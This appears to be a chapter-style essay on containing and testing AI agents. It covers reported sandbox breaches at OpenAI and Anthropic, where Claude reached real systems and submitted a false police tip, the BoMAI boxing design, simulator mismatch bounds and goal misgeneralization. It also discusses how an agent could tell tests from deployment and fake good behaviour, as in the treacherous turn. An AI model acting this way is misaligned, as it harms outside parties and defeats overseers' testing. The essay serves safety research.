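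On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during a training exercise that the company had meant to keep offline. OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument from evidence about risk, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the company decided to pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and carried out further attacks on the system itself. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October.

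OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models continually try to get through these defenses. The company says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

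These attacks showed that even a few permitted connections can give an agent internet access. After July, OpenAI had kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Its attacking agents found flaws in almost every one of those services that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened its network. An effect belongs in *E* if the agent can bring it about, even through a connection nobody intended it to use.

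OpenAI also built a central system, Control Room, that can cut off a research job's model output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that this takes at most 35 seconds from the instruction to stop, and that all such jobs are blocked if Control Room fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time a monitor needs to notice a problem, and an agent working at computer speed can do a lot both before the monitor notices and before the output stops.

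In four cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. The test environments were not sealed, and the models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the unsealed environments to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

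These cases were difficult to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases as severe. A developer can therefore believe for months that a test is isolated when it isn't.

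Some evidence suggests that a properly built sandbox can contain a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent evaluations of unreleased models. Where the company had used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find faulty settings that models had used, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

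In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted forms it should not have, and obtained data that normally required a token or a fee. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

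One of the forms was a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Claude submitted the tip on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, a delay the police called unacceptable. The tip did little damage, but the test wasn't isolated in the sense defined above, because Anthropic didn't control the spam filter that prevented the harm.

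Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. In tests, Anthropic's detection and blocking tools stopped all the reported cases. This is only weak evidence that they would stop future cases, because Anthropic already knew what the reported ones looked like.

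### An agent with no reason to get out

The measures at OpenAI and Anthropic are meant to contain an agent that may have a reason to leave. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that removes this reason.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, *m*. The operator can leave early by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens and sets the episode's remaining rewards to zero. At every step, BoMAI chooses the action it expects to give the largest total reward over the rest of the current episode, ignoring rewards in later episodes.

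The safety argument is short.

1. The agent acts only to increase its reward in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room.
3. By the time the operator leaves, all the rewards for that episode are final.
4. Therefore nothing that the agent could bring about outside would increase the reward it is trying to obtain.

An ordinary reward-maximising agent could gain by taking control of whatever supplies its rewards and disabling anyone who might interfere. BoMAI would gain nothing from this, even if it knew how.

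The agent still has to learn where its rewards come from. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, the agent can't tell from its experience whether its reward is the number the operator types or the number stored in memory. If it is the stored number, the agent might gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the memory.

Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ units of memory gets an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is ½, a theory that needs ten more units than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. They hope that a theory that tracks events outside the room during an episode will need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

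Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will eventually settle permanently on harmless theories, meaning theories on which it can't raise its current rewards through the outside world. The theorem doesn't specify when this will happen or how small β must be. For the period before then, they argue only informally that the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They also acknowledge that nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

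The theorem assumes that the true theory is among those the agent considers, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. It also assumes that every harmful theory that predicts accurately enough needs more memory than the true one. This last assumption depends on the sealed room. If information could leak out during an episode and its effects could come back to change the rewards, the true theory would be one of the harmful ones. The assumption would then fail, because a theory can't need more memory than itself. So the theorem assumes that the sealed room works and doesn't show that anyone can build one.

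Cohen and colleagues sketch such a box separately. The operator sits in a glass room surrounded, in order, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio waves. If the pressure rises in either near-vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation with the operator inside. They consider the risk to the operator much smaller than a coal miner's. They also check whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, which pass through almost everything, and conclude that a human body stops only about one every few years. They aim to keep the information that escapes below a chosen limit, and don't claim to reduce it to zero.

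The operator still leaves at the end with whatever the agent wrote. That answer might be convincing but wrong, because BoMAI's reward depends on convincing the operator. Cohen and colleagues think that people can fix this by trial and error, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the proposal. They would not accept trial and error for a failure that threatened human existence, but BoMAI has no reason to cause one. This argument addresses deliberate harm well but is less convincing for accidents, because a flawed design for a chemical plant could kill people even if the agent gained nothing from their deaths.

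### Whether boxing during training is enough

BoMAI never leaves its room, whereas the office developer wants to train an agent in a box and then let it out. On LessWrong, tgb asked about this more common plan: if training penalises every attempt to escape or deceive, and the same system runs after release, why would it start doing things that never benefited it?

Donald Hobson answered that training selects agents only by their behavior during training, so it can't distinguish an agent that always behaves well from one that behaves well in the box and dangerously outside it. Which one the developer gets depends on which the training process finds more easily. Hobson expected something like Bostrom's treacherous turn from almost any agent that had goals in the real world and understood its situation. He added that researchers had not settled which training processes have this problem.

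Charlie Steiner, another contributor, argued that such an agent might arise because developers will want systems that model the world and care about what happens in it, which would make them good at driving cars or running businesses. Such an agent may also work out that it is in a box and plan accordingly. tgb objected that training would select against any system that tried to break out. Steiner replied that human reasoning evolved because it helped people reproduce, but people then used it to invent condoms.

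Hobson's first point is logical, but his expectation about which policy training will find is an empirical claim. tgb's doubt is a stronger objection to that claim than to the first point, since an agent penalised for every escape attempt might learn a general aversion to escaping. The developer can't tell from the training score which policy the agent learned.

Exact correspondence would remove the problem, but sealing the box makes correspondence harder to achieve.

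### The conflict with correspondence

An agent's next observation usually depends on what its last action did. When developers stop an action from reaching the world, they also lose the world's response and have to invent a substitute. Every closed channel could therefore make testing differ from deployment. For the office agent, the differences might look like this.

| Channel the developer closes | Substitute in the test | What the agent meets in deployment |
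|---|---|---|
| Payments through a real bank | A database of balances | A bank that delays, questions or reverses payments |
| Email to real suppliers | Programs that write replies | People who telephone, lose patience or lie in new ways |
| The live web | Stored copies of pages | Pages that change, and forms that have consequences |
| Staff who act on its advice | Staff who only score it | Staff who act on it and come back with the results |

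A careful programmer can build a close substitute for a bank, because a bank accepts a limited range of instructions and documents how it responds to them. Nobody can do this for the whole internet. OpenAI's substitute is an "offline world" of indexed and stored web material, as described in Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation, but acknowledges that live access is useful for teaching web skills.

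Stored pages are probably good enough to test whether an agent can find a fact, but much less useful for testing whether it will refrain from submitting a form to the police, because the form in a stored copy goes nowhere. A developer could build a working imitation of that one website, but would first have to think of it, and the Philadelphia tip came from example tasks on randomly chosen pages. Going offline made such accidents less likely, but it also removed one of Anthropic's ways of discovering them. A job that consists of acting on the open internet can't be tested with the agent sealed off from it.

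Isolation also has considerable practical drawbacks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that, before OpenAI changed its policy, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said that separating AI data centres from the internet would essentially mean moving research teams into them, whether in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefits would justify this for a company acting alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer pointed out that the training environments are harder to secure because thousands of researchers build and modify them.

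Developers usually handle the conflict by opening the channels gradually. OpenAI relies most heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, then gives the model wider access when its own employees use it and, later, when the public does. Each step makes the setting more realistic and less isolated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and improved the model's training and monitoring before restoring limited access.

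This is a strong argument for gradual release as long as people can correct the failures that turn up. For a catastrophic failure, the argument faces the King Lear problem, because the step that reveals the failure may also cause the damage.

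## Matching the test environment to deployment

To seal a test off from the world, developers replace real banks, suppliers and websites with imitations. Even when an imitation is very close, the test record can provide almost no evidence about rare failures. The correspondence condition is hard to meet because it covers whole sequences of events, and small mismatches add up over a long job.

### Whole histories

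A policy's output can depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far, so correspondence has to cover whole histories. A history of *T* steps is the sequence *h* = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*_T, *a*_T) of observations and actions. Correspondence means that each history has the same probability in testing as in deployment under the policy the developer intends to release.

The test environment has to match how often inputs occur together, as well as how often each occurs. Suppose that in both the simulated company and the real firm, one supplier in 100 sends new bank details and one in 100 sends an unusually large invoice. In the simulation the two events are independent, so they coincide for one supplier in 10,000. At the real firm, thieves send both together, so this dangerous combination occurs for one supplier in 100, a hundred times as often as in the simulation.

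Whether the test environment matches deployment also depends on the agent's policy. A simulator that doesn't model phone calls can match the real firm for a cautious agent that only answers its mail, but not for a bolder agent that phones suppliers.

### How much a small mismatch allows

No simulator matches the world exactly, so the developer needs to know what an approximate match is worth. The standard measure of mismatch is the *total variation distance*. If history *h* has probability *P*(*h*) in testing and *Q*(*h*) in deployment, the distance is

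*d* = ½ Σ |*P*(*h*) − *Q*(*h*)|,

where the sum runs over all possible histories. It is 0 when the two settings match exactly and 1 when no history can occur in both.

Let *B* be the set of histories that count as failures. The difference *Q*(*B*) − *P*(*B*) is largest when *B* contains exactly the histories that are more common in deployment, and then it equals *d*. So for any kind of failure,

*Q*(*B*) ≤ *P*(*B*) + *d*.

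Suppose the agent fails once in a million test episodes and the distance is 0.01. Its failure rate in deployment could then be as high as 0.010001, or about one in a hundred, which is about 10,000 times the rate in testing. This would happen if one real day in a hundred contained something the simulator never produces, and the agent failed on every such day.

More testing in the same simulator barely lowers the limit on the real firm's failure rate. By the rule of three, 10,000 failure-free days limit the failure rate in testing to 0.0003, and a million limit it to 0.000003. Adding a distance of 0.01 gives limits of 0.0103 and 0.010003 for the real firm.

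The bound describes the worst case and can be far too pessimistic. If every real letter has a letterhead that no simulated letter has, the distance is 1 and the bound rules nothing out, even though an agent that ignores letterheads would behave identically in both settings. The developer can treat histories that differ only in the letterhead as the same, but only if there is good reason to think the agent ignores it. That is not a safe assumption about an agent that looks for signs of a test.

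Another bound, based on how many times more common an event is in deployment than in the test, works better for rare failures. In the earlier example, one invoice in a thousand was forged in the simulation and one in fifty at the real firm. The distance per invoice is 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.019, which allows nearly two extra failures per hundred invoices. But if the forgeries look alike in both settings, no type of invoice is more than 20 times as common at the real firm, so no failure can be more than 20 times as common either. An agent that fails on one simulated invoice in a million will fail on at most 20 real ones in a million. This bound is useful only if the test includes everything that can happen in deployment, because the ratio is infinite for any deployment event that never occurs in the test.

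The developer needs real data to measure the mismatch. Suppose the developer examines records of 300 real working days and finds nothing that the simulator couldn't have produced. By the rule of three, up to 1% of real days could still contain something new. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million real days, or 12 years of records from a thousand firms working 250 days a year. Those records would also come from human bookkeepers, and suppliers may send different mail to an AI agent.

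### Mismatch over time

These figures treat a whole day as one unit, but an agent may take hundreds of steps in a day, each with its own small mismatch. Suppose that after any given history, the distance between the two distributions of the next observation is at most ε. Imagine running the agent in both settings side by side. As long as the two runs have been identical so far, a suitable pairing of the random events makes the next observation the same in both with probability at least 1 − ε. The policy is also the same, so the next action can be the same too. The two runs therefore stay identical for *T* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, and the distance between whole histories is at most

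1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 500, this comes to about 0.39. The distance reaches that figure if each step in deployment has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing something the simulator never produces. About 39% of real days would then contain at least one such event. The agent may handle most of these events well, but the test provides no evidence that it will.

To keep the distance for a 500-step day below 0.01, the developer would have to reduce the mismatch per step to about 0.00002. Even then, the distance could reach about 0.92 over a working year of 250 days. The ratio bound grows more slowly when it applies. If no observation is more than 1.001 times as likely in deployment as in testing, then no 500-step history is more than about 1.65 times as likely.

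### Why deployment is hard to reproduce

The most obvious obstacle is that the world is complicated. A programmer might list most of what happens in the accounts office of a medium-sized firm, but nobody could list all the situations the chief executive of Amazon might face. A court ruling, a warehouse fire and a competitor's price cut can happen in the same week and affect each other.

An agent also changes its own situation. If the office agent pays every invoice on the day it arrives, suppliers may start asking for payment in advance. A simulator has to reproduce people's reactions to things that no bookkeeper has done. The distribution of situations in deployment depends on the final policy, which doesn't exist until training ends, so the developer has to build the simulator before anyone can observe what it should imitate. If the developer then retrains the agent to fix a fault, the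 distribution may change again.

People adapt to the agent, and some of them are hostile. Suppose the agent rejects every forgery except the one in 10,000 that uses a certain odd phrasing. A thief who keeps trying will eventually find the phrasing, use it in every later forgery and sell it to others, so the agent's failure rate on forgeries could rise from 0.0001 in a random sample to nearly 1. Honest people adapt too. A supplier that notices the agent always reorders after a 5% discount may raise its prices by 5% before offering one.

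A test environment can't include inputs that nobody can produce yet. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge to find its two prime factors. Developers who don't know the factors can't put them in a test, but an agent that later saw them could check them by multiplication. The agent could in principle behave well until then. This example is contrived, but for the same reason, today's simulators don't include next year's tax law or software that nobody has written.

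A deployed agent may also work for longer than any test lasted, and in many places at once. Suppose a thousand firms use copies of the office agent, and each copy fails on average one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, about one firm has a problem each day, and its bank can probably help. But the copies have the same weights, so the same unusual event, such as a faulty update to a popular accounting program, might make them all fail together. All thousand firms would then have a problem on one day in a thousand, and none on the other days. The average is one failure a day in both cases, and a test with a single simulated company can't distinguish them. It also can't show how the copies affect each other, such as when they all switch to the cheapest supplier and it runs out of stock.

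### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

Robotics researchers have dealt with mismatch for years in *sim-to-real transfer*, which means training a policy in simulation and then using it on a physical machine. For example, OpenAI trained a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the project began in May 2017, and a simulated hand solved the cube that July. A year later, the real hand could manipulate only a plain block. It solved the cube in October 2019, 27 months after the simulated hand.

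Much of the work in between went into the simulator. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, gave the real and simulated hands the same commands and found visible differences in how the joints moved. They added simulated tendons and pulleys and adjusted the model until the movements matched more closely. They also had to round the edges of the simulated cube's pieces, because a cube with perfectly sharp edges jammed too easily. The improved hand model raised the average number of face rotations from 4.8 to 14.30, a result in the paper's appendix that Irpan (2019) highlighted in a critique of the project.

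Calibration alone was not enough, so Akkaya and colleagues also varied the simulator, a technique called *domain randomization*. A policy that works across many simulated worlds with different friction, weights and delays may also work in the real one. They began with a single world based on measurements of the real hand, and widened the range of variation whenever the policy did well. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the cube's width from about 49 to 66 millimetres. The policy trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

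They measured the effect on the simpler task of turning a block to a series of target positions, with a maximum score of 50 successes in a row. They ran each policy for 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the robot.

| How they varied the simulator | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Ranges widened automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
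| Ranges widened automatically, largest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies had nearly the same score in simulation, but the one with the slightly lower score did about five times as well on the robot. A developer who had only the simulated scores would have chosen the worse policy.

The same problem was clearer in the vision system. Without randomization, the network that estimated the cube's orientation had an average error of 3.95 degrees on simulated images and 128.83 degrees on real ones. Randomizing the training images raised the error on simulated images to 6.52 degrees but cut the error on real ones to 7.81 degrees, which made the network usable outside the simulator.

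The deployment environment also changed during the project. Akkaya and colleagues reran an unchanged policy from their earlier work, and its average on the robot fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0. They presumed that changes to the physical setup and the simulation had caused the drop.

The final system solved the cube in 60% of trials with a scramble that needed 15 face rotations, and in 20% with the hardest kind, which needs 26. Each policy had ten trials, so 20% means two successes. Irpan objected that these results relied on a special cube with Bluetooth sensors that reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the rates fell to 20% and 0%.

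Irpan's more general criticism is that randomization can vary only what the simulator contains. If a simulator has no magnetic forces, a policy trained in it won't learn how two magnets move, no matter how much the developer varies their friction and mass. Friction and lighting are easy to vary because programmers know about them, but effects that nobody thought to model are harder to include. Irpan suggested collecting at least some real data during training to reveal these effects, but left open whether rich enough simulators and enough computing power might eventually make such data unnecessary.

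### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A robot hand holding a cube will usually drop it if the physics are unfamiliar. An agent can also fail in unfamiliar situations while remaining fully competent, which is usually more worrying.

Early experiments on unfamiliar situations didn't separate the two kinds of failure. Kenton and colleagues used boards of five by five squares with one goal and one square of lava. An ordinary agent still walked into lava on new boards after training on 1,000 others. The new boards came from the same distribution as the old ones, so correspondence held and the agent had seen too few examples. Kenton and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents generalized perfectly after training on 10,000 similar boards. They suspected that the danger was harder to learn in CoinRun, the video game they tried next, because an agent that has jumped towards lava can't turn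 back in mid-air, so it commits itself several steps before the harm.

More examples don't help if they all share the same misleading feature. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also used CoinRun, where an agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When they moved it to random places, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as going to the coin in every training level.

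Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns a low reward in a new setting while its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of another goal than like an aimless rule. This requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and another goal, a *proxy*, that correlates with the intended one in training but not in the new setting. Both conditions are common in complex tasks. An agent that keeps its skills can use them to bring about outcomes that no incompetent agent could reach, whereas one that loses them can only cause accidents.

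The office agent might make the same mistake. Suppose every honest supplier in the simulated company has worked with it for at least a year, while every thief is new. An agent that learned "pay old suppliers" would then produce the same records over 10,000 days as one that learned "pay genuine invoices". But if a thief at the real firm took over an old supplier's email account and sent a fake invoice, the agent that learned to pay old suppliers would pay it.

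A test score can easily make this look like partial success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the usual way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. Agents often run into the coin by accident on their way across, so the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

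Developers can detect an agent's reliance on a proxy by breaking the link between the proxy and the goal. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020), Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm. In agent A's training, the reward was always on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and reward location. When tested in mazes that followed agent A's training pattern, both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the reward was there. When the experimenters placed the reward independently of the floor, agent B still went to it with probability 0.996, but agent A's probability fell to 0.536, close to chance, because it had been following the floor. Déletang and colleagues note that finding out which feature an agent relies on can be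 much harder than discovering that it doesn't rely on the right one.

Goals will arguably go wrong in new situations more often than skills do. Suppose an agent has picked up a false belief about logarithms in training. When it designs a bridge, its calculations won't agree with each other and the simulated bridge will fall down, so a capable agent will look for the error and correct it. If the agent has instead picked up a slightly wrong goal, such as making people dependent on it, nothing in the world will contradict that goal. The agent could still correct itself if it wanted to have the values its developers intended, but that wish is itself a goal, which training would first have to instil accurately.

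### Training on the situations that matter

If a proxy survives because training lacks the situations that expose it, the obvious remedy is to include some. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and that randomizing it in more levels improved it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level went to the coin wherever it was.

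Other tasks need more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then gradually enlarged the area in which the cheese could appear. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably indicated where the cheese was.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why it may not be enough to include a few training situations that distinguish a proxy from the true goal. Ordinary training aims to maximise the average reward, but in practice it stops a little short of the maximum. Let α be the proportion of training levels in which the proxy and the true goal call for different behaviour, and let ε be the largest shortfall at which training can stop, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent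 that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most α overall. If α is no greater than ε, training can therefore end with this agent. Their theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which goal is easier to learn through the training process.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the worst-case *regret* instead. An agent's regret on a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward the agent gets. During training, an adversary searches for levels with high regret and gives them to the agent. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it. They prove that an agent within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever mixture of the available levels it meets there.

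The experiments compared ordinary randomized training with regret-based training on three maze tasks. They varied α, the share of training levels where the proxy goal and the intended goal require different behavior, from 0.001% to 10%, then evaluated the agents on levels of that kind. With randomized training, agents pursued the proxy in two of the tasks until α reached about 10%. In the third task, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Regret-based methods generally needed fewer such levels. In the task with cheese in the corner, all of them worked at 1%, and some worked with even less.

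In practice, the methods fell short of the theorem's guarantee. To calculate regret, the adversary has to know the best achievable reward, which is usually unknown. In a task about collecting keys to open chests, one of the more advanced methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated that reward badly. When the experimenters supplied the correct value, the same method succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero proportion of revealing levels they tried. When there were no revealing levels, it could succeed only if it was able to create some by editing other levels.

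The proof also assumes that the adversary can generate every situation that may occur in deployment, and that the reward is correct in all of them. The second assumption is a form of the loss condition. Even a small ε can still allow catastrophes. If the agent loses its whole reward for an episode when it causes a catastrophe, a regret of 0.01 allows a catastrophe in one of every hundred episodes.

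### Safe behaviour on unfamiliar tasks

The mazes test whether an agent keeps the right goal. A customer may also give the office agent a task it never practised, such as running the payroll, and expect it done competently and carefully. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether competence and care carry over equally well to new tasks.

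Researchers trained agents to imitate either a teacher that performed tasks safely or one that ignored safety, then measured how closely the agents matched their teacher on other tasks. In one experiment, the agent flew a simulated quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, to various destinations. The safe teacher either avoided forbidden regions or coped with disturbances such as wind. In another experiment, LLaMA-3.2, a small language model with one billion weights, managed customer records through a simulated web browser. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without instructions to follow safety rules such as warning the user about an invalid email address.

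| Agent and teacher | Error on practised tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter, copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Quadcopter, ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Customer records, safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Customer records, ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |

The errors measure the difference between the agent's output and the teacher's, so the quadcopter's figures aren't comparable with the language model's. The two agents were almost equally good on practised tasks, but on customer records the error rose by about 57% for the agent with the safe teacher and by about 7% for the other.

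Slutzky and colleagues argue that this is partly a property of safety itself. They study a simple kind of control problem, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state, the agent's action and a disturbance. Each task has a best ordinary controller, which ignores the worst possible disturbances, and a best safe controller, which guards against them. The *Lipschitz constant* measures how sharply the best controller can change when the task changes slightly. When it is large, two similar tasks may need very different controllers, so examples of one are a poor guide to the other. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, the constant for safe control is at least a certain multiple of the constant for ordinary control. The multiple is arbitrarily large in some systems, but in others it is below one, and then the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder. In their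 simulations, though, the estimated constant was consistently larger for safe control.

These experiments cover only agents that learn by imitation, and the language model was tiny by the standards of 2026. The errors are differences from a safe teacher's behaviour, and an agent can differ from its teacher and still be safe. Still, the result suggests that if the office agent does the payroll competently without having practised it, the developer can't conclude that it will also recognise fraudulent payroll requests.

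### Whether an approximate match is good enough

Many engineers would answer that it is unreasonable to require the test environment to match deployment exactly. Pilots learn emergency procedures in simulators that differ from real aircraft in many ways, and what they learn carries over. On this view, a developer needs a roughly accurate simulator and enough variety that the real world is unlikely to present anything fundamentally new.

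The ratio bound makes this reply precise. Suppose the developer tests an agent in a wide mixture of simulated worlds, and a proportion *w* of the test episodes come from a world exactly like the real one. The developer doesn't need to know which world that is. If the agent fails in a proportion *p* of all test episodes, its failure rate in the real world is at most *p*/*w*, because otherwise the failures in the matching world alone would make up more than *p* of all test episodes. If *p* is one in a million and *w* is one in a thousand, the agent fails in at most one real episode in a thousand. Testing in varied worlds therefore gives a guarantee as long as *w* isn't zero, although a weaker one than testing only in an exact match.

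The experiments partly support the reply. An agent that had seen coins in a fifth of each level could find them anywhere. OpenAI's robot hand could still turn the cube while wearing a rubber glove, with some of its fingers tied together, or while someone prodded it with a toy giraffe, though it had trained under none of these conditions. Akkaya and colleagues found that the policy used its memory to identify what kind of environment it was in and adjust its movements, so it didn't need to have trained in that exact environment.

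The same experiments show how the reply can fail. The hand was more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, before it had adjusted, so adjusting would not help if the first mistake were catastrophic. The share of levels that had to be varied to remove a proxy ranged from about 1% in one maze task to about 10% in two others, and the experimenters knew in advance which proxy to look for. In Irpan's magnet example, *w* is zero, and randomizing the same simulator further would not change that.

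None of these studies measured a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a million. A robot that solves the hardest scrambles in two trials out of ten is a great achievement in robotics, but that result is evidence about typical performance, and a safety case for catastrophic failures depends on rare events. For ordinary failures, varied training followed by cautious use is a sensible policy, because the developer can correct the simulator whenever reality differs from it. OpenAI's researchers did this for more than two years, and the worst result of a failed attempt was usually a dropped cube.

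## An agent that can tell a test from the real thing

OpenAI's robot hand dropped cubes because the real world differed from its simulator in ways its training had not covered. The hand had no goal that gave it a reason to behave differently outside the simulator. A small mismatch is much more dangerous when an agent can notice it and has a reason to act on it.

Suppose one real day in a hundred contains something the simulated company never produces. If the office agent is clumsy and mishandles one such day in fifty, the mismatch adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to its daily failure rate. If it instead treats anything new as a sign that the money is real and steals each time, the mismatch adds 0.01, fifty times as much, even though its test record could be the same in both cases.

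The agent doesn't need a conspicuous sign. Suppose 50% of simulated letters and 55% of real ones greet the reader by first name. One letter tells the agent almost nothing. But if the letters are independent, each real one adds on average

0.55 × ln(0.55/0.50) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.50) ≈ 0.005

to the logarithm of the odds that the firm is real. A thousand letters add about 5, which multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 150. An agent that remembers its mail could become fairly sure where it is from a difference that no tester would think worth correcting.

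### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's treacherous turn is the extreme case, in which the agent behaves well until it is too strong for anyone to stop. An agent could do this without malice if it had a goal that its developers would reject and some understanding of its situation. Revealing the goal now would lead them to retrain it or switch it off, while cooperating might let it pursue the goal later without interference. Good behaviour is therefore a sensible plan for agents with a wide range of bad goals. Bostrom adds that the agent might also hide abilities that would alarm the testers. It might even accept being switched off if it expected the developers to build a successor with a similar goal.

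Goal misgeneralization involves no concealment. When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, training it on a few levels with the coin moved largely fixed the problem. But an agent that recognises such levels as tests could fetch the coin in every one of them and still keep its old goal.

The agent also need not start misbehaving on the day of release. An office agent that could steal only a little from one firm might work honestly for two years, until a thousand firms depended on it, and then steal from all of them. Its clean record from those two years would not show how it would act once it had that opportunity.

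### What a passed test is worth

Yudkowsky's answer to Danaher, with its con man who hands over five-dollar bills, rests on Bayes's theorem. What matters about a piece of good behaviour is how much more likely an honest agent is to produce it than a dishonest one. How kind or cooperative it looks is irrelevant. Call an agent a *pretender* if it behaves well in tests only in order to get through them. Then

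odds of a pretender after a pass = odds before × P(pass | pretender) / P(pass | honest).

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose an honest agent always passes, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the office agent is a pretender. If a pretender always passes too, the ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 10% however many tests the agent passes.

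If each test independently catches half of all pretenders, the ratio for five passes is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. The odds fall to 1 to 288, and the probability to about 0.35%. Testing then works very well, even though each test is weak.

Unlike five coin tosses, five tests of one strategic agent are not independent, because the results all depend on whether the agent can recognise the tests that this team builds. Suppose half of all pretenders recognise every test and pass, while the other half recognise none and fail. Each test on its own still catches half of the pretenders, but those that pass the first test will also pass the rest.

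| Tests passed | Pretenders always pass | Each test independently catches half | Half of pretenders recognise every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.35% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 10% | About 1 in 9.4 million | 5.3% |

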